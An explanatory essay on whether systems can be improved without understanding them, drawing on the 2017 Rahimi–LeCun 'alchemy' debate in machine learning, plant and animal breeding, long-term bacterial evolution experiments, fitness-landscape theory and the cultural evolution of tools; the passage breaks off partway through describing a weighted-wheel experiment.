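# Can a system be improved without understanding how it works? Evidence from evolution, engineering and machine learning

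## What counts as improving a system, and what counts as understanding it

Improving a system means changing it so that it does better on some measure, such as how much grain a crop yields or how few mistakes a program makes. Understanding a system means, roughly, knowing why it behaves as it does. Breeders and engineers have repeatedly improved things whose workings they could not explain, and researchers in artificial intelligence do so routinely. Yet people often assume that improvement depends on understanding, and that, for instance, nobody could make a more intelligent machine without first learning how intelligence works.

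Those researchers quarrelled about this in public in December 2017. Ali Rahimi, then at Google, said in a speech at NIPS, a leading conference on machine learning (the field that builds programs which learn from data), that the field had become "alchemy". He was accepting an award for an older paper written with Benjamin Recht of Berkeley. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), the comparison carried both credit and criticism. Alchemists discovered metallurgy, glass-making and various medicines, but they also believed for a very long time that they could turn base metals into gold.

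Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the comparison insulting and, worse, wrong. The telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. LeCun's explanation was that theorists left to themselves study simple phenomena, and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance. He also thought the complaint was dangerous. Neural networks, the learning programs behind most of today's AI, had worked well decades earlier, but nobody could prove that their training would settle on an answer. By LeCun's account, the field dropped them for more than ten years in favour of methods that came with proofs. He likened this to looking for lost car keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else.

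Rahimi answered LeCun within hours and conceded a good deal. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, he wrote that "math for math's sake won't help" and that alchemical methods speed the field up and fix immediate problems. He wanted "simple experiments" and "simple theorems", small enough for a newcomer to learn from. *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), which Rahimi and Recht posted the week after the talk, emphasized the experiments. It took as its model the physicist who runs controlled tests to explain a puzzling system, and it treated "because it worked" as a justification of last resort. LeCun liked the idea of simple theorems but doubted that there are any specific to neural networks, just as there is no simple general formula for the motion of three bodies under gravity.

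More than eight years later, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) still describes the field's training methods as largely the product of trial and error, though it argues that a theory is emerging.

Much of the heat in 2017 came from two loose words. "Works" can mean several things, and so can "understand".

### Vary, test, keep

Suppose a sealed water pump has three unlabelled dials, each numbered from 0 to 99, and a gauge that shows litres per minute. Someone who knows nothing about pumps turns one dial by a notch and reads the gauge. They leave the dial there if the flow has risen and turn it back if the flow has dropped, then try another notch or another dial. After an afternoon of this, the pump very probably delivers more water, but the person still doesn't know what is inside it.

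*Search* means trying variants of a system and keeping those that do better on some test. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The trial-and-error method* lists other names for this procedure, including the philosopher Karl Popper's "trial and error-elimination", the psychologist Donald Campbell's "blind variation and selective retention", and "generate and test", from the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. *Tuning* is search that only adjusts the settings of an existing design. Turning the pump's three dials is tuning, which cannot add a fourth dial. Swapping in impellers of random shapes would be a wider search. The *score* is the measured result used to compare variants, here the reading on the gauge.

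Improving a system without understanding it requires variants to try, a score that separates them, and a way to keep gains. Biologists list much the same conditions for natural selection. In a standard version, set out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007), the members of a species differ, offspring resemble their parents, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. The number of offspring is the score, and inheritance preserves the gains.

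Without a score that registers partial success, a search can take far longer. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar who learns nothing until the door opens will try about half of the 100¹⁰ combinations on average, or fifty billion billion. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct number, the burglar can set the dials one at a time, with about fifty tries for each and five hundred in total. For a safe with three dials, like the pump, the averages are 500,000 tries without the clicks and 150 with them. The clicks shorten the search by revealing partial success, but the burglar knows no more about how locks work.

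Retention matters just as much, and Simon illustrated this with a parable too. Two watchmakers build watches of a thousand parts, and phone calls keep interrupting them. One watchmaker's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down. The other builds stable units of ten parts and joins ten of those into larger units, so an interruption loses him only a little work. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, the first watchmaker takes about four thousand times as long to finish a watch.

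Each dial on Simon's faulty safe has a correct number regardless of the others. The parts of real systems are seldom so independent, and Simon himself allowed that the safe might exaggerate the reduction in trials. When parts interact, a change that helps in one arrangement can hurt in another. *An Addendum to Alchemy* gives an example. Practitioners adjust the design of a neural network until the usual training procedure can train it. If they then switch to a procedure that fits the training data faster and better, the network can do worse on new data, because its design was selected to suit the old procedure.

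The loop does not determine what the score should be. If a pump delivers more water while its bearings wear out, it has improved according to the gauge, and the operator can see only the gauge. "Improvement" in this sense always means improvement on a particular score, which may or may not make the owner better off.

Some writers think there is no real alternative to the loop of trial and selection. Simon held that human problem solving, even at its most insightful, consists of "varying mixtures of trial and error and selectivity". Campbell went further, arguing that blind variation and selective retention are fundamental to every genuine increase in knowledge. *Without Miracles*, a book on selection theories of knowledge, discusses the worry that such a claim may be true merely by definition, in which case no discovery could count against it. Simon's version is more useful here because it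 allows for degrees of selectivity. In his account, selectivity comes partly from feedback during the search and partly from previous experience, which lets the searcher skip paths that would have failed. On this view, knowledge reduces the number of trials needed, by an amount that depends on the kind of knowledge.

### Four grades of knowledge

Boiling an egg is enough to show the differences.

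A cook at sea level has found that boiling an egg for three minutes gives the result she likes. She knows that this setting works, and that knowledge is enough in her own kitchen but not when she moves to the mountains. According to Colorado State University Extension's *High Elevation Food Preparation Guide*, a "3-minute" egg may need five minutes at 5,000 feet. She could not have predicted this from her recipe, because she had never had reason to think that altitude mattered.

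Suppose she boils eggs in several towns up the mountain and writes down the times. The times rise steadily with elevation, so she can estimate fairly well how long an egg will take in a town she has never visited. This is an *empirical law*, a measured regularity that predicts results without saying what causes them. The boiling point of water follows another. It is 212 °F at sea level, 203 °F at 5,000 feet and 193 °F at 10,000 feet, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) puts the drop at just under 1 °F for every 500 feet. A cook can use such figures without knowing about air pressure. But she can't use her table to work out whether a bigger flame would help, because it records only elevations and times.

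She could answer with a *causal model*, an account of which parts produce which effects that is good enough to predict the result of a change not yet tried. Air is thinner higher up and presses less on the water, so the water boils at a lower temperature and the egg cooks more slowly. It follows that a bigger flame won't help, because water that is already boiling gets no hotter, and USDA gives cooks this advice. It also follows that a sealed pot that traps steam should cook the egg faster, since higher pressure raises the boiling point. Home canners use the same effect to bring the inside of a pressure canner to 240 °F.

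A *general theory* also covers cases that have little to do with the one at hand. Charles Williams of the University of Exeter used the heat diffusion equation to calculate how long to boil an egg. He treated the egg as a uniform sphere that is ready when the edge of the yolk reaches about 63 °C, and found that the time grows with the two-thirds power of the egg's mass. We can therefore predict, without testing it, that an egg eight times as heavy should take four times as long. The equation comes from an 1822 book on heat flow by the French mathematician Joseph Fourier. According to CSIRO's *Boil an egg*, scientists now use it in fields from weather prediction to plant biology.

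Theory can also suggest a method that cooks were unlikely to find by chance. The white and yolk of an egg set best at different temperatures, which is hard to arrange when both are in the same shell. In *Periodic cooking of eggs*, Di Lorenzo, Romano and colleagues used mathematical models and simulation to design a way of cooking each at its own temperature without separating them, and then tried it on real eggs. The recipe moves the egg between water at 100 °C and water at 30 °C every two minutes, for 32 minutes in all. The team had a head start because some members already used changing temperatures and pressures to form layers in plastic foams, according to *A meticulous thermodynamic recipe for cooking eggs* in Physics Today. The method still depended on measurement, because Fourier's equation does not include the temperature at which yolk sets.

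Philosophers who write about understanding why something is so usually tie it to grasping a "because". *Knowledge Versus Understanding* adopts the formula that one must grasp that "*p* because *q*". By that standard, the cook who can explain the role of air pressure understands, but the cook with only her list of times does not yet. The causal model is therefore the natural place on this scale to say that understanding begins. Counting an empirical law as understanding would leave far fewer cases of improvement without it, while requiring a general theory would make such cases very common.

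Distinguishing these grades of understanding also makes the 2017 dispute between Rahimi and LeCun look smaller. François Chollet, then at Google, complained in a *Science* article excerpted by MindBlog (2018) that researchers adopt pet ways of tuning the "learning rate", which governs how much a program corrects itself after each mistake, without understanding why one is better than another. Their understanding is of the same grade as in the three-minute egg example. Rahimi's main remedy, in the same article, was to delete the parts of an algorithm one at a time and see what each does. Such an experiment yields at least part of a causal model and needs no general theory. LeCun was objecting to a different demand, that a method should come with a proof before anyone uses it. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory from the following weeks, conceded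 that point to LeCun where the goal is practical, but added that someone who seeks understanding does well to start with the cases that are easiest to analyze.

Both men accepted that a field can get results before its theory explains them. They disagreed about how much harm comes from leaving those results unexplained, and Rahimi thought it depended on the use. "If you're building photo-sharing services, alchemy is fine," he wrote, as quoted in Live Science's *Google AI Expert*. He was concerned about systems that govern healthcare and public debate.

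### Whose understanding?

So far, the discussion has been about knowledge held by the person making the improvement. Knowledge might also lie in the process that produces the improvement or in the resulting product, and arguments about intelligence go wrong when people confuse these three.

The best-known phrase on this subject is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "competence without comprehension". *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (Dennett, 2009) takes its title from a Victorian critic, Robert MacKenzie, who complained in 1868 that in Darwin's theory "Absolute Ignorance is the artificer". Dennett thought this intended refutation was an accurate summary of the theory, and he compared it with a parallel idea from the mathematician Alan Turing. The "computers" of Turing's youth were people, many of them with mathematics degrees, and Turing saw that a machine could do their sums without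 knowing what arithmetic is.

The two cases differ in what lacks understanding. Turing understood arithmetic very well, but his machine did not. Natural selection has no designer, and the process does not understand what it is doing, though some of its products, including people, do understand things. Dennett compares a lobster trap with the sieve that a caddis fly larva builds to strain food from the water. Both have features that are there for good reasons, and the reasons are strikingly similar. The reasons for the sieve's features are not represented anywhere, either in the larva's brain or in the process that shaped it. The makers of lobster traps mostly do know why a trap has the shape it has, and one patent application explains it, although Dennett allows that some features may have come from centuries of blind trial.

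In a later book, Dennett contrasted a termite mound, which nobody planned, with Antoni Gaudí's basilica in Barcelona, which Gaudí thought out in advance. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* objects that this removes an all-knowing designer from nature but brings back a far-sighted one to explain human design. The objection has some merit. A reason given in a patent application need not have guided the person who made the first trap, and people are good at explaining afterwards what they found by trial and error. So a designer's own account is weak evidence of understanding. Correctly predicting the effect of a change before anyone has made it is better evidence. The Naples team did this when it simulated an egg before putting it in the water.

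Whether a product understands anything is harder to settle, especially if it is a neural network. Many argue that learning programs predict rather than understand. *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences*, a review of the field, finds this view harder to defend once such programs form internal representations and what look like their own theoretical variables. Dennett thought the distinction would blur, because the more a system can do, the less convincing it is to insist that it comprehends nothing. But people can try to improve a system without settling this question. A network might understand a great deal while the people who trained it understand very little about it, and only their ignorance bears on whether they can make the next one better.

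In these terms, the common assumption is that people cannot improve a system without at least a causal model of it. A single well-documented counterexample would refute that, and the pump suggests that counterexamples should not be hard to find. It is much less clear how far people can improve a system without such a model before progress stalls, or before the changes do harm that the score does not measure. The answer may well differ between a plough and a mind, and it depends on details that the basic loop leaves out, such as how many trials people can run and how strongly the system's parts affect one another.

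## How natural selection and breeding improve organisms, and what limits them

Natural selection is a search that nobody directs. For example, red deer hinds on the Scottish island of Rum calve on different dates, and their daughters inherit part of that difference. Hinds that calve early tend to raise more offspring over their lives. Genes that favour early calving therefore become slightly more common in the next generation, the average calving date gets slightly earlier, and the process repeats. Mutations, which are copying errors in DNA, keep supplying new differences, and they arise whether or not they would help the animal.

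Breeding works by the same process as natural selection, except that the breeder chooses which traits lead to more offspring. A farmer who wants more wool breeds from the sheep with the heaviest fleeces and sells the rest, so the sheep with the heaviest fleeces leave the most lambs. Farmers did this for thousands of years without a workable theory of heredity. Even Charles Darwin, who opened *On the Origin of Species* with a chapter on domestic breeds, later published a theory of inheritance that was wrong.

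### Predicting a gain without knowing a gene

Suppose a flock averages 4 kg of wool a year, and the farmer breeds only from rams and ewes that average 5 kg. Breeders call the gap between the chosen parents and the whole flock the selection differential, S. Here it is 1 kg. The lambs won't average 5 kg when they grow up, because some of the parents owed their fleeces to good pasture, and lambs don't inherit pasture. The heritability, h², is the fraction of the parents' advantage that does reach the offspring. (Strictly, it is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genes whose effects simply add up.) The expected gain, R, is then

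R = h²S

With a heritability of 0.3, R is 0.3 × 1 kg = 0.3 kg, so the next generation should average 4.3 kg. A farmer who can choose the ewes but not the rams gets half that gain.

The breeder's equation also applies to natural selection. *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date* applies it to red deer. The selection differential for calving date was −1.37 days and the heritability was 0.17, so the equation predicts that calving will shift about a quarter of a day earlier per generation.

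None of this involves identifying genes. The farmer gets S by weighing and h² by checking how closely relatives in a pedigree resemble one another. Another way to find h² is to breed for several generations and compare the gain with the selection differential, as *Artificial selection reveals complex genetic architecture of shoot branching* did over ten generations of thale cress. Breeders call the result the realised heritability. *Reinventing quantitative genetics for plant breeding* credits the equation to the American animal breeder Jay Lush, who was using it in the 1930s, before anyone knew that genes consist of DNA.

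Breeders use the breeder's equation as an empirical law, much as a cook uses a table of boiling times. There is some theory behind it, but the theory relies on an assumption that nobody can check directly. In *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*, Houchmandzadeh (2013) points out that the equation depends heavily on the parents' genetic values following a bell curve. Breeders can't see those values, only traits such as an animal's fleece.

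### A hundred generations of maize

The longest test of breeding guided only by measurement began at the University of Illinois in 1896, four years before biologists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's work on heredity. Cyril Hopkins wanted to change the chemistry of maize kernels, because stock feeders would pay for more protein and makers of starch and syrup preferred less.

*Ten Generations of Corn Breeding* (Smith, 1908) describes how Hopkins bred corn for protein and oil content. He first established that all the kernels on one ear have nearly the same composition, while different ears of the same variety differ a good deal. He could therefore analyse a few rows of kernels and, if he liked the result, plant the rest of the ear. From 163 ears of a local variety called Burr's White, he took the 24 richest and 12 poorest in protein, and the 24 richest and 12 poorest in oil. Each of the four groups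 was planted in its own isolated plot. Every year the team analysed ears from each plot and again chose seed in the same direction, using a numbering system to trace each ear's ancestry through the maternal line.

After ten generations of selection in maize, protein had risen from 10.92 percent to 14.26 in one strain and fallen to 8.64 in another. Oil had risen from 4.70 percent to 7.37 in one strain and fallen to 2.66 in another. By the sixty-first generation, the strains' averages lay outside the range breeders had found in unselected maize, according to Dudley (2007) in *From Means to QTL*. By about the hundredth, the High Oil strain held 22.4 percent oil and the High Protein strain 26.9 percent protein, though starch fell as oil and protein rose. The two low strains stopped responding to selection. According to *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, Low Oil has almost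 no oil left to remove, and Low Protein is presumably at the minimum protein a viable seed can have.

High Oil gained 2.2 grams of oil per kilogram in each of the first nine generations and still gained 1.6 per generation after the fifty-ninth, even though realised heritability (h²) had dropped from 0.50 to 0.08. Dudley notes that ears in the high strains came to differ more from one another, so the best fifth stood further above the average. The breeder's equation suggests that this larger selection differential (S) made up for much of the loss in h².

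Much later, geneticists crossed the high and low oil strains and traced the difference in oil to at least 50 regions of the genome, none of which accounted for more than 2 percent of it, as *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports. The Illinois team had made the useful versions of dozens of genes more common without being able to identify any of the genes. Dudley thinks the response lasted mainly because many genes were involved and their useful versions were rare at the start, so selection could go on combining them for a century. But some of the gain had other sources. The team began to add nitrogen fertiliser in the fifty-third generation, and the High Protein strain then gained protein almost twice as fast. New mutations and interactions between genes may also have contributed.

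The breeders were much worse at forecasting than at breeding. In *Predicted and Actual Responses During Long-Term Selection for Chemical Composition in Maize*, Leng (1961) compared sixty generations of results with what one would have predicted at each stage. Earlier workers had made twelve forecasts by extending the trend lines, and got two or perhaps three right. Protein in the Low Protein strain, for example, hardly changed between the seventh and twenty-eighth generations, then fell steadily until the fiftieth. A version of the breeder's equation did little better when used to forecast ten generations at a time. Of 24 forecasts, 14 were too high, 5 too low and 5 reasonably accurate. The geneticist Douglas Falconer had already warned that the equation strictly covers only the next generation, because selection changes both the heritability and the spread of the trait, and the forecast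 depends on both.

Leng then estimated the High Oil strain's future oil content from the parts of the kernel. Most of the oil in a maize kernel is in the germ, the part that grows into a plant. Between the sixth and fortieth generations, the germ had grown from 14 to 21.5 percent of the kernel, and the oil in the germ had risen from 42 to 47 percent. If both trends continued to the sixtieth generation, the germ would make up 26 percent of the kernel and be half oil, so its oil would be 13 percent of the kernel. Oil elsewhere in the kernel would add 1.9 percentage points, for a total of 14.9 percent. The strain reached 14.8 percent, whereas the breeder's equation gave 17.2. The same method worked fairly well for Low Oil, but nobody knew how to divide up protein in a similar way.

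There are only two forecasts, and Leng made them after the results were known. Still, knowing which part of the kernel carries the oil is a small piece of a causal model, and it seems to have made it possible to forecast much further ahead. It made no difference to the breeding, which had already been working without it.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Unlike the Illinois team, the biologist Richard Lenski did not choose a trait to select for or pick which organisms would reproduce in the experiment he set up in 1988. He started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from one ancestral strain, each in its own flask. Every day someone moves 0.1 ml from each flask into 9.9 ml of fresh medium. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations, until they have used up the glucose. Those that leave more descendants by the time of the transfer make up a larger share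 of the next day's population.

The lab freezes a sample of the bacteria every 500 generations and can later thaw them alive. Researchers can therefore mix evolved bacteria with their ancestor, let them compete for the same sugar, and count each type before and after. Fitness is the ratio of their growth rates in that contest. A mutant with a fitness of 1.1 doubles about 7.3 times a day while its rivals double 6.6 times. Its numbers relative to theirs grow by a factor of about 1.6 a day, so it can go from one cell in a million to half the population in about a month. Many helpful mutants are lost early because each transfer keeps only one cell in a hundred.

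A high score here means that the evolved bacteria outcompete their ancestor, and *The stagnation paradox* warns against reading more into it. When grown alone in a flask, the evolved bacteria produce fewer cells than the ancestor, although their cells are larger.

Biologists had generally expected that a population in an unchanging environment would run out of improvements. Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski tested this in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations* (2013), using 50,000 generations of data. They fitted two curves to the average fitness w at generation t. One was a hyperbola that levels off at a fitness of about 1.7. The other was a power law,

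w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

which slows down but has no ceiling. It puts fitness at 1.37 after 5,000 generations and 1.70 after 50,000, so ten times as many generations bring a bit less than twice the gain. The power law fitted better. More tellingly, when the team fitted both curves to the first 20,000 generations only, the power law correctly predicted the later ones and the hyperbola fell short.

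In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) then tested both curves on bacteria that had evolved for another 10,000 generations. They ran more than 1,100 contests with nine of the populations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, fitness rose by 5.1 percent. The power law had predicted 3.9 percent and the hyperbola 1.3 percent.

These forecasts are better evidence than the closeness of the fit. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, again fitted similar curves to the original measurements and found that the power law still accounted for slightly more of the variation than the hyperbola, 70.1 percent against 68.2. Barrick (2025) reports in *Return of the coli* that the bacteria had reached 82,500 generations by November 2025.

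The reason the gains get smaller is harder to establish. Couce et al. (2024), in *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, measured the effects of mutations across the genome in the ancestor and in evolved strains. The overall pattern of effects stayed much the same, except that strongly helpful mutations became scarcer. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that the slowing fitness curve fits several explanations about equally well, including some in which mutations do not interact at all, so the curve alone can't show which is right.

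### How long an eye would take

Breeding maize for more oil increases something the kernels already contain. Whether small gains can also add up to a complicated organ is a separate question, and the eye has been the standard example since Darwin discussed it. Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger estimated how long an eye would take to evolve in *A Pessimistic Estimate of the Time Required for an Eye to Evolve* (1994).

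Nilsson and Pelger modelled the evolution of an eye from a flat patch of light-sensitive cells, between a transparent layer and a dark one, to an eye like that of a fish. They scored the eye by how finely it could resolve detail. First the patch sinks into a cup, which lets it tell the direction of light. Then the opening narrows and the image sharpens. Finally a lens forms as the proteins in the middle of the eye become denser. Nilsson and Pelger divided this route into 1,829 steps, each of which changes some length or concentration by 1 percent. Multiplied together, these steps amount to a change by a factor of about 80 million (1.01 to the power of 1,829).

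The breeder's equation then gives the rate of change. Nilsson and Pelger assumed a heritability of 0.5, a natural spread (one standard deviation) of only 1 percent of the average, and selection so weak that successful parents exceed the average by only a hundredth of that spread. S is then 0.01 percent and R is 0.005 percent per generation. At that rate, a change by a factor of 80 million takes about 364,000 generations. For a small animal that breeds once a year, this is less than half a million years, a short time on the scale of animal evolution.

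The calculation starts with working light-sensitive cells and assumes that heritable variation is available at every step, including for the proteins of the lens. It leaves out the nerves and brain that use the image. *The Evolution of Complex Organs* correctly describes it as a theoretical model, although people often call it a simulation. No random mutants competed in it; two people who understood optics laid out a route and calculated how long selection would need to follow it. A web tool for varying the assumptions has given the result preliminary support, although *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* mentions as a possible limitation that it deals only with geometry.

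The estimate does counter the objection that there was not enough time. There was plenty if a path of successive improvements exists and selection can keep to it.

### Why blind changes get harder as more traits must fit together

Every change in the eye calculation is an improvement, but a random mutation may not be. It may also alter several traits at once, improving some and worsening others. The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher worked out the consequences in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930).

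Fisher imagined an organism as a point in a space with *n* dimensions, one for each trait. The best combination of traits is another point, a distance *d* away. A mutation moves the organism a distance *r* in a random direction, and it helps if the organism ends up closer to the best point.

Let θ be the angle between the direction of the mutation and the direction of the best point. By the law of cosines, the square of the new distance is d² + r² − 2dr cos θ. This is less than d² only if cos θ is greater than r/2d. For a random direction in *n* dimensions, cos θ averages zero, and when *n* is large it closely follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√n. The chance that a mutation helps is therefore about

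P ≈ 1 − Φ(r√n / 2d)

where Φ(x) is the fraction of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. For mutations that cover a tenth of the distance to the best point (r = 0.1d), the formula gives these chances:

| Traits, *n* | r√n / 2d | Chance that a mutation helps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | about 44% |
| 1,000 | 1.58 | about 6% |
| 10,000 | 5 | about 3 in 10 million |

This is because, with thousands of dimensions, nearly every random direction is almost at right angles to the target, and a step at right angles takes the organism slightly further away. On a flat map, by contrast, many random directions lead roughly towards a given town.

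Large mutations are likely to be harmful, but smaller ones have a better chance of helping. With 10,000 traits, a mutation of about 0.003d again has a 44 percent chance of being beneficial. But it also improves the organism far less, and the Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura later pointed out that a mutation with a tiny advantage usually dies out by chance while it is still rare.

Another way to avoid this problem is for each change to affect only a few traits. In 2008, Günter Wagner and colleagues reported that most of the gene regions they mapped in mice affected only a small number of the seventy skeletal traits they measured. Simon's watchmaker, who builds stable units of ten parts, benefits from a similar arrangement. If mutations in general are as confined as these, then the relevant *n* for most of them is nearer to ten than to ten thousand, and Fisher's lower odds of improvement apply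 only to changes that disturb the whole organism.

Fisher's model also suggests one reason why Lenski's bacteria may improve more and more slowly. As a population gets closer to the best point, *d* shrinks, so a mutation of a given size is larger relative to *d* and less likely to help. Couce's finding that strongly helpful mutations become scarce fits this explanation, but it also fits others.

### Peaks that selection cannot leave, and peaks it cannot reach

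Fisher's model has only one best point, and the path to it is always smooth, but real organisms may have many such points. In 1932 the American geneticist Sewall Wright pictured this as what biologists now call a *fitness landscape*. Each point is a possible design, neighbouring points differ by one small change, and height represents the score. Selection moves a population uphill. A *local optimum* is a hilltop, a design that no single small change improves, though better designs exist elsewhere.

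Natural selection can get stuck at a local peak, where any single genetic change makes an organism less fit, even if a combination of changes would make it fitter. Two genes are enough to create one. Suppose an animal has a fitness of 100, which falls to 95 with a change to either gene alone but rises to 130 with both. Selection removes each change whenever it appears alone, so fitness stays at 100. Local peaks are numerous when the effect of one change depends heavily on which others are present.

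The standard example from anatomy is the recurrent laryngeal nerve, which runs from the brain to the larynx. On the left side, it goes down into the chest, passes under the aorta, and comes back up the neck. In a giraffe the detour is several metres long. The route made sense in our fish-like ancestors, which had no necks and whose hearts lay close to their gills. As necks grew longer, the nerve was on the wrong side of the aorta. Making it slightly longer worked every time, whereas moving it to the other side would have meant rearranging how the embryo grows, with no useful halfway stage.

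In fewer than one person in a hundred, the nerve on the right side runs straight to the larynx because an artery in the chest has developed abnormally. The shorter route therefore comes with a risk that the artery will press on the gullet.

Populations do sometimes get off a peak. In a small population a harmful change can spread by luck, and sex can bring together changes that arose in different animals. One of Lenski's twelve populations may have been prepared by accident for a later improvement. After some 31,000 generations it evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical that had been in the flasks all along but that neither the ancestor nor the other eleven populations could use. When Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski thawed older samples and reran evolution from them in 2008, bacteria from the later samples were more likely to evolve the ability again. At least one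 earlier mutation had apparently made it possible, and that mutation had spread for reasons unrelated to citrate.

Artem Kaznatcheev showed in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019) that a population may not reach even the nearest fitness peak in a reasonable time, contrary to what biologists had long assumed. He borrowed a distinction from computer science, which classifies problems by how quickly the work needed to solve them grows with their size. The number of steps to a peak grows moderately with the number of genes on what he calls easy landscapes, but exponentially on hard ones. If, for example, the path doubled in length with every two genes added, 200 genes would make it about 10³⁰ steps long.

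Some of the hard landscapes have a single peak and no traps, yet a population that keeps taking the available improvements follows an enormously long route to the top. Kaznatcheev proved a stronger result for other hard landscapes, which are rugged. On these, no evolutionary process can find even a local peak quickly, including processes that sometimes go downhill. The stronger result assumes a conjecture about computation that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

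On a hard landscape, a population that never reaches a peak can keep improving. Kaznatcheev also showed that on such landscapes the advantage of the next available mutation must shrink more slowly than exponentially, following a power law like those used to explain the continuing gains in Lenski's flasks. That agreement is suggestive, but other models also produce power laws, and Kaznatcheev leaves open how many natural landscapes are hard.

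*The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) analyses how long a population needs to find a genetic sequence with a new function. On many fitness landscapes, this time grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, even when selection favours changes towards the target across a wide range of sequences. The paper proposes that a population can avoid this delay if some process keeps producing new copies of a sequence already close to the target, as gene duplication can. The population then gets many short attempts instead of one long one.

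### Why search works at all

David Wolpert and William Macready raised a broader objection to blind search in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). They considered every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of designs, weighting each equally. They proved that, averaged over all these assignments, any two search methods that never test the same design twice do equally well after the same number of trials. On this average, a method that moves toward higher-scoring designs does no better than one that moves toward lower-scoring designs or picks at random.

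Suppose three designs, A, B and C, can each pass or fail a test, which gives eight possible combinations of results. If A passes, four combinations remain. B passes in two of these, and C passes in two. The result for A therefore gives no guidance about which design to try next, whatever rule is used to choose.

In a 2002 book, also called *No Free Lunch*, the intelligent design advocate William Dembski used these theorems to argue that Darwinian evolution could not work unless somebody had already put the necessary information into the landscape. Wolpert reviewed the book and found the argument too vague to count as a proof.

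Any such use of the theorem is weak because its average counts all eight worlds equally, which assumes that one test has no bearing on another. In the sealed water pump with three dials, the flow with a dial at 41 would have nothing to do with the flow at 40. Almost all the conceivable ways to assign flows to the pump's million settings are jumbled like that. But under the physical laws that govern water and metal, a small turn of a dial on a real pump usually has a small effect. A method that relies on neighbouring settings being alike therefore does well on real pumps, and this is offset in the average by poor results on jumbled pumps that nobody will ever use.

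So a search works only if good designs tend to resemble other good designs, and if each variation is small. Nobody has to know why good designs resemble each other. Hopkins did not know what a gene was when he planted his 24 oiliest ears of corn. He needed only for oily ears to have oily descendants, and he could check that in the laboratory each autumn.

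## Tools improved by people who could not explain them

People never copy tools quite exactly, and they tend to copy the ones that work best. A tool can therefore improve over generations of copies, much as corn can be bred for its oil content.

Violins may have been improved by makers who could not explain why their changes worked. Air moves in and out of a violin through its sound holes, and their shape affects how powerfully the instrument sounds. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* (Derex, 2022) describes research that traced how this shape changed. Over several centuries, makers of the violin's ancestors moved from round holes to f-shaped ones, which doubled the efficiency of the air resonance. Over the next two centuries, the f-holes grew about 30 percent longer, which raised the power by roughly another 60 percent. The rate of change is consistent with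 makers copying one another slightly inaccurately and keeping the designs that sounded stronger. But some makers may have experimented on purpose, and researchers can't tell from the instruments alone.

Researchers disagree about how much of traditional technology people developed without understanding why it worked. The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich defend the cultural niche hypothesis, which holds that a bow or a kayak has too many interacting features for any one person to work out. They argue that such tools reached their present form because each generation copied what worked and added small improvements, often without knowing why they helped. Supporters of the rival cognitive niche hypothesis argue that people invented these tools because humans are unusually good at reasoning about cause and effect.

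The French psychologist François Osiurak has developed a version of the second view that focuses on tools. In *The elephant in the room*, Osiurak and Reynaud complain that most accounts dwell on teaching and imitation and play down "technical reasoning", their term for the ability to think about the physical properties of objects and apply what one learns to new situations. In *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, Derex and Boyd agree that people reason in complex ways, but object that people who relied on such reasoning alone would spend too much time and energy acquiring each skill.

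Henrich often illustrates the copying account with stories of explorers who went hungry. Henrich (2023) describes a party of 27 experienced frontiersmen who set off towards the Pacific and soon could not find food. They could not catch fish after their fishhook broke, and they failed to make the kinds of spears, weirs and canoes that local people routinely used. Such stories are good evidence that capable adults can't reinvent a technology in a few weeks while short of food, but they don't show whether the people who already had the technology understood it.

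### A wheel with four weights

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment that measured improvement and understanding separately. They built a wheel with four spokes and put a sliding weight on each. Each weight could sit at any of 12 positions, which gives 12⁴ = 20,736 possible settings. University students in Lille chose the settings on a computer, an experimenter moved the weights, and the computer timed the wheel as it rolled about a metre down a sloping track.

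The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia and its balance. Keeping the weights close to the hub gives the wheel a low moment of inertia, so it is easier to speed up. But the wheel gets a better start if it is lopsided, with the top and right-hand weights further out, because their fall helps to turn it. Moving those weights outwards raises the moment of inertia, so the best setting is a compromise.

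The students worked in chains of five, and members of a chain never met. Each student had five tries. Everyone except the first could see the last two settings the previous student had tried, with their speeds. Students earned more money for faster wheels, and more still if the next person in the chain did well.

After the five tries, each student took a test of understanding. The computer showed ten pairs of wheels, and the student had to say which wheel in each pair would reach the bottom first, or that there would be no difference. In five pairs the wheels differed in moment of inertia, and in the other five they differed in the position of the centre of mass.

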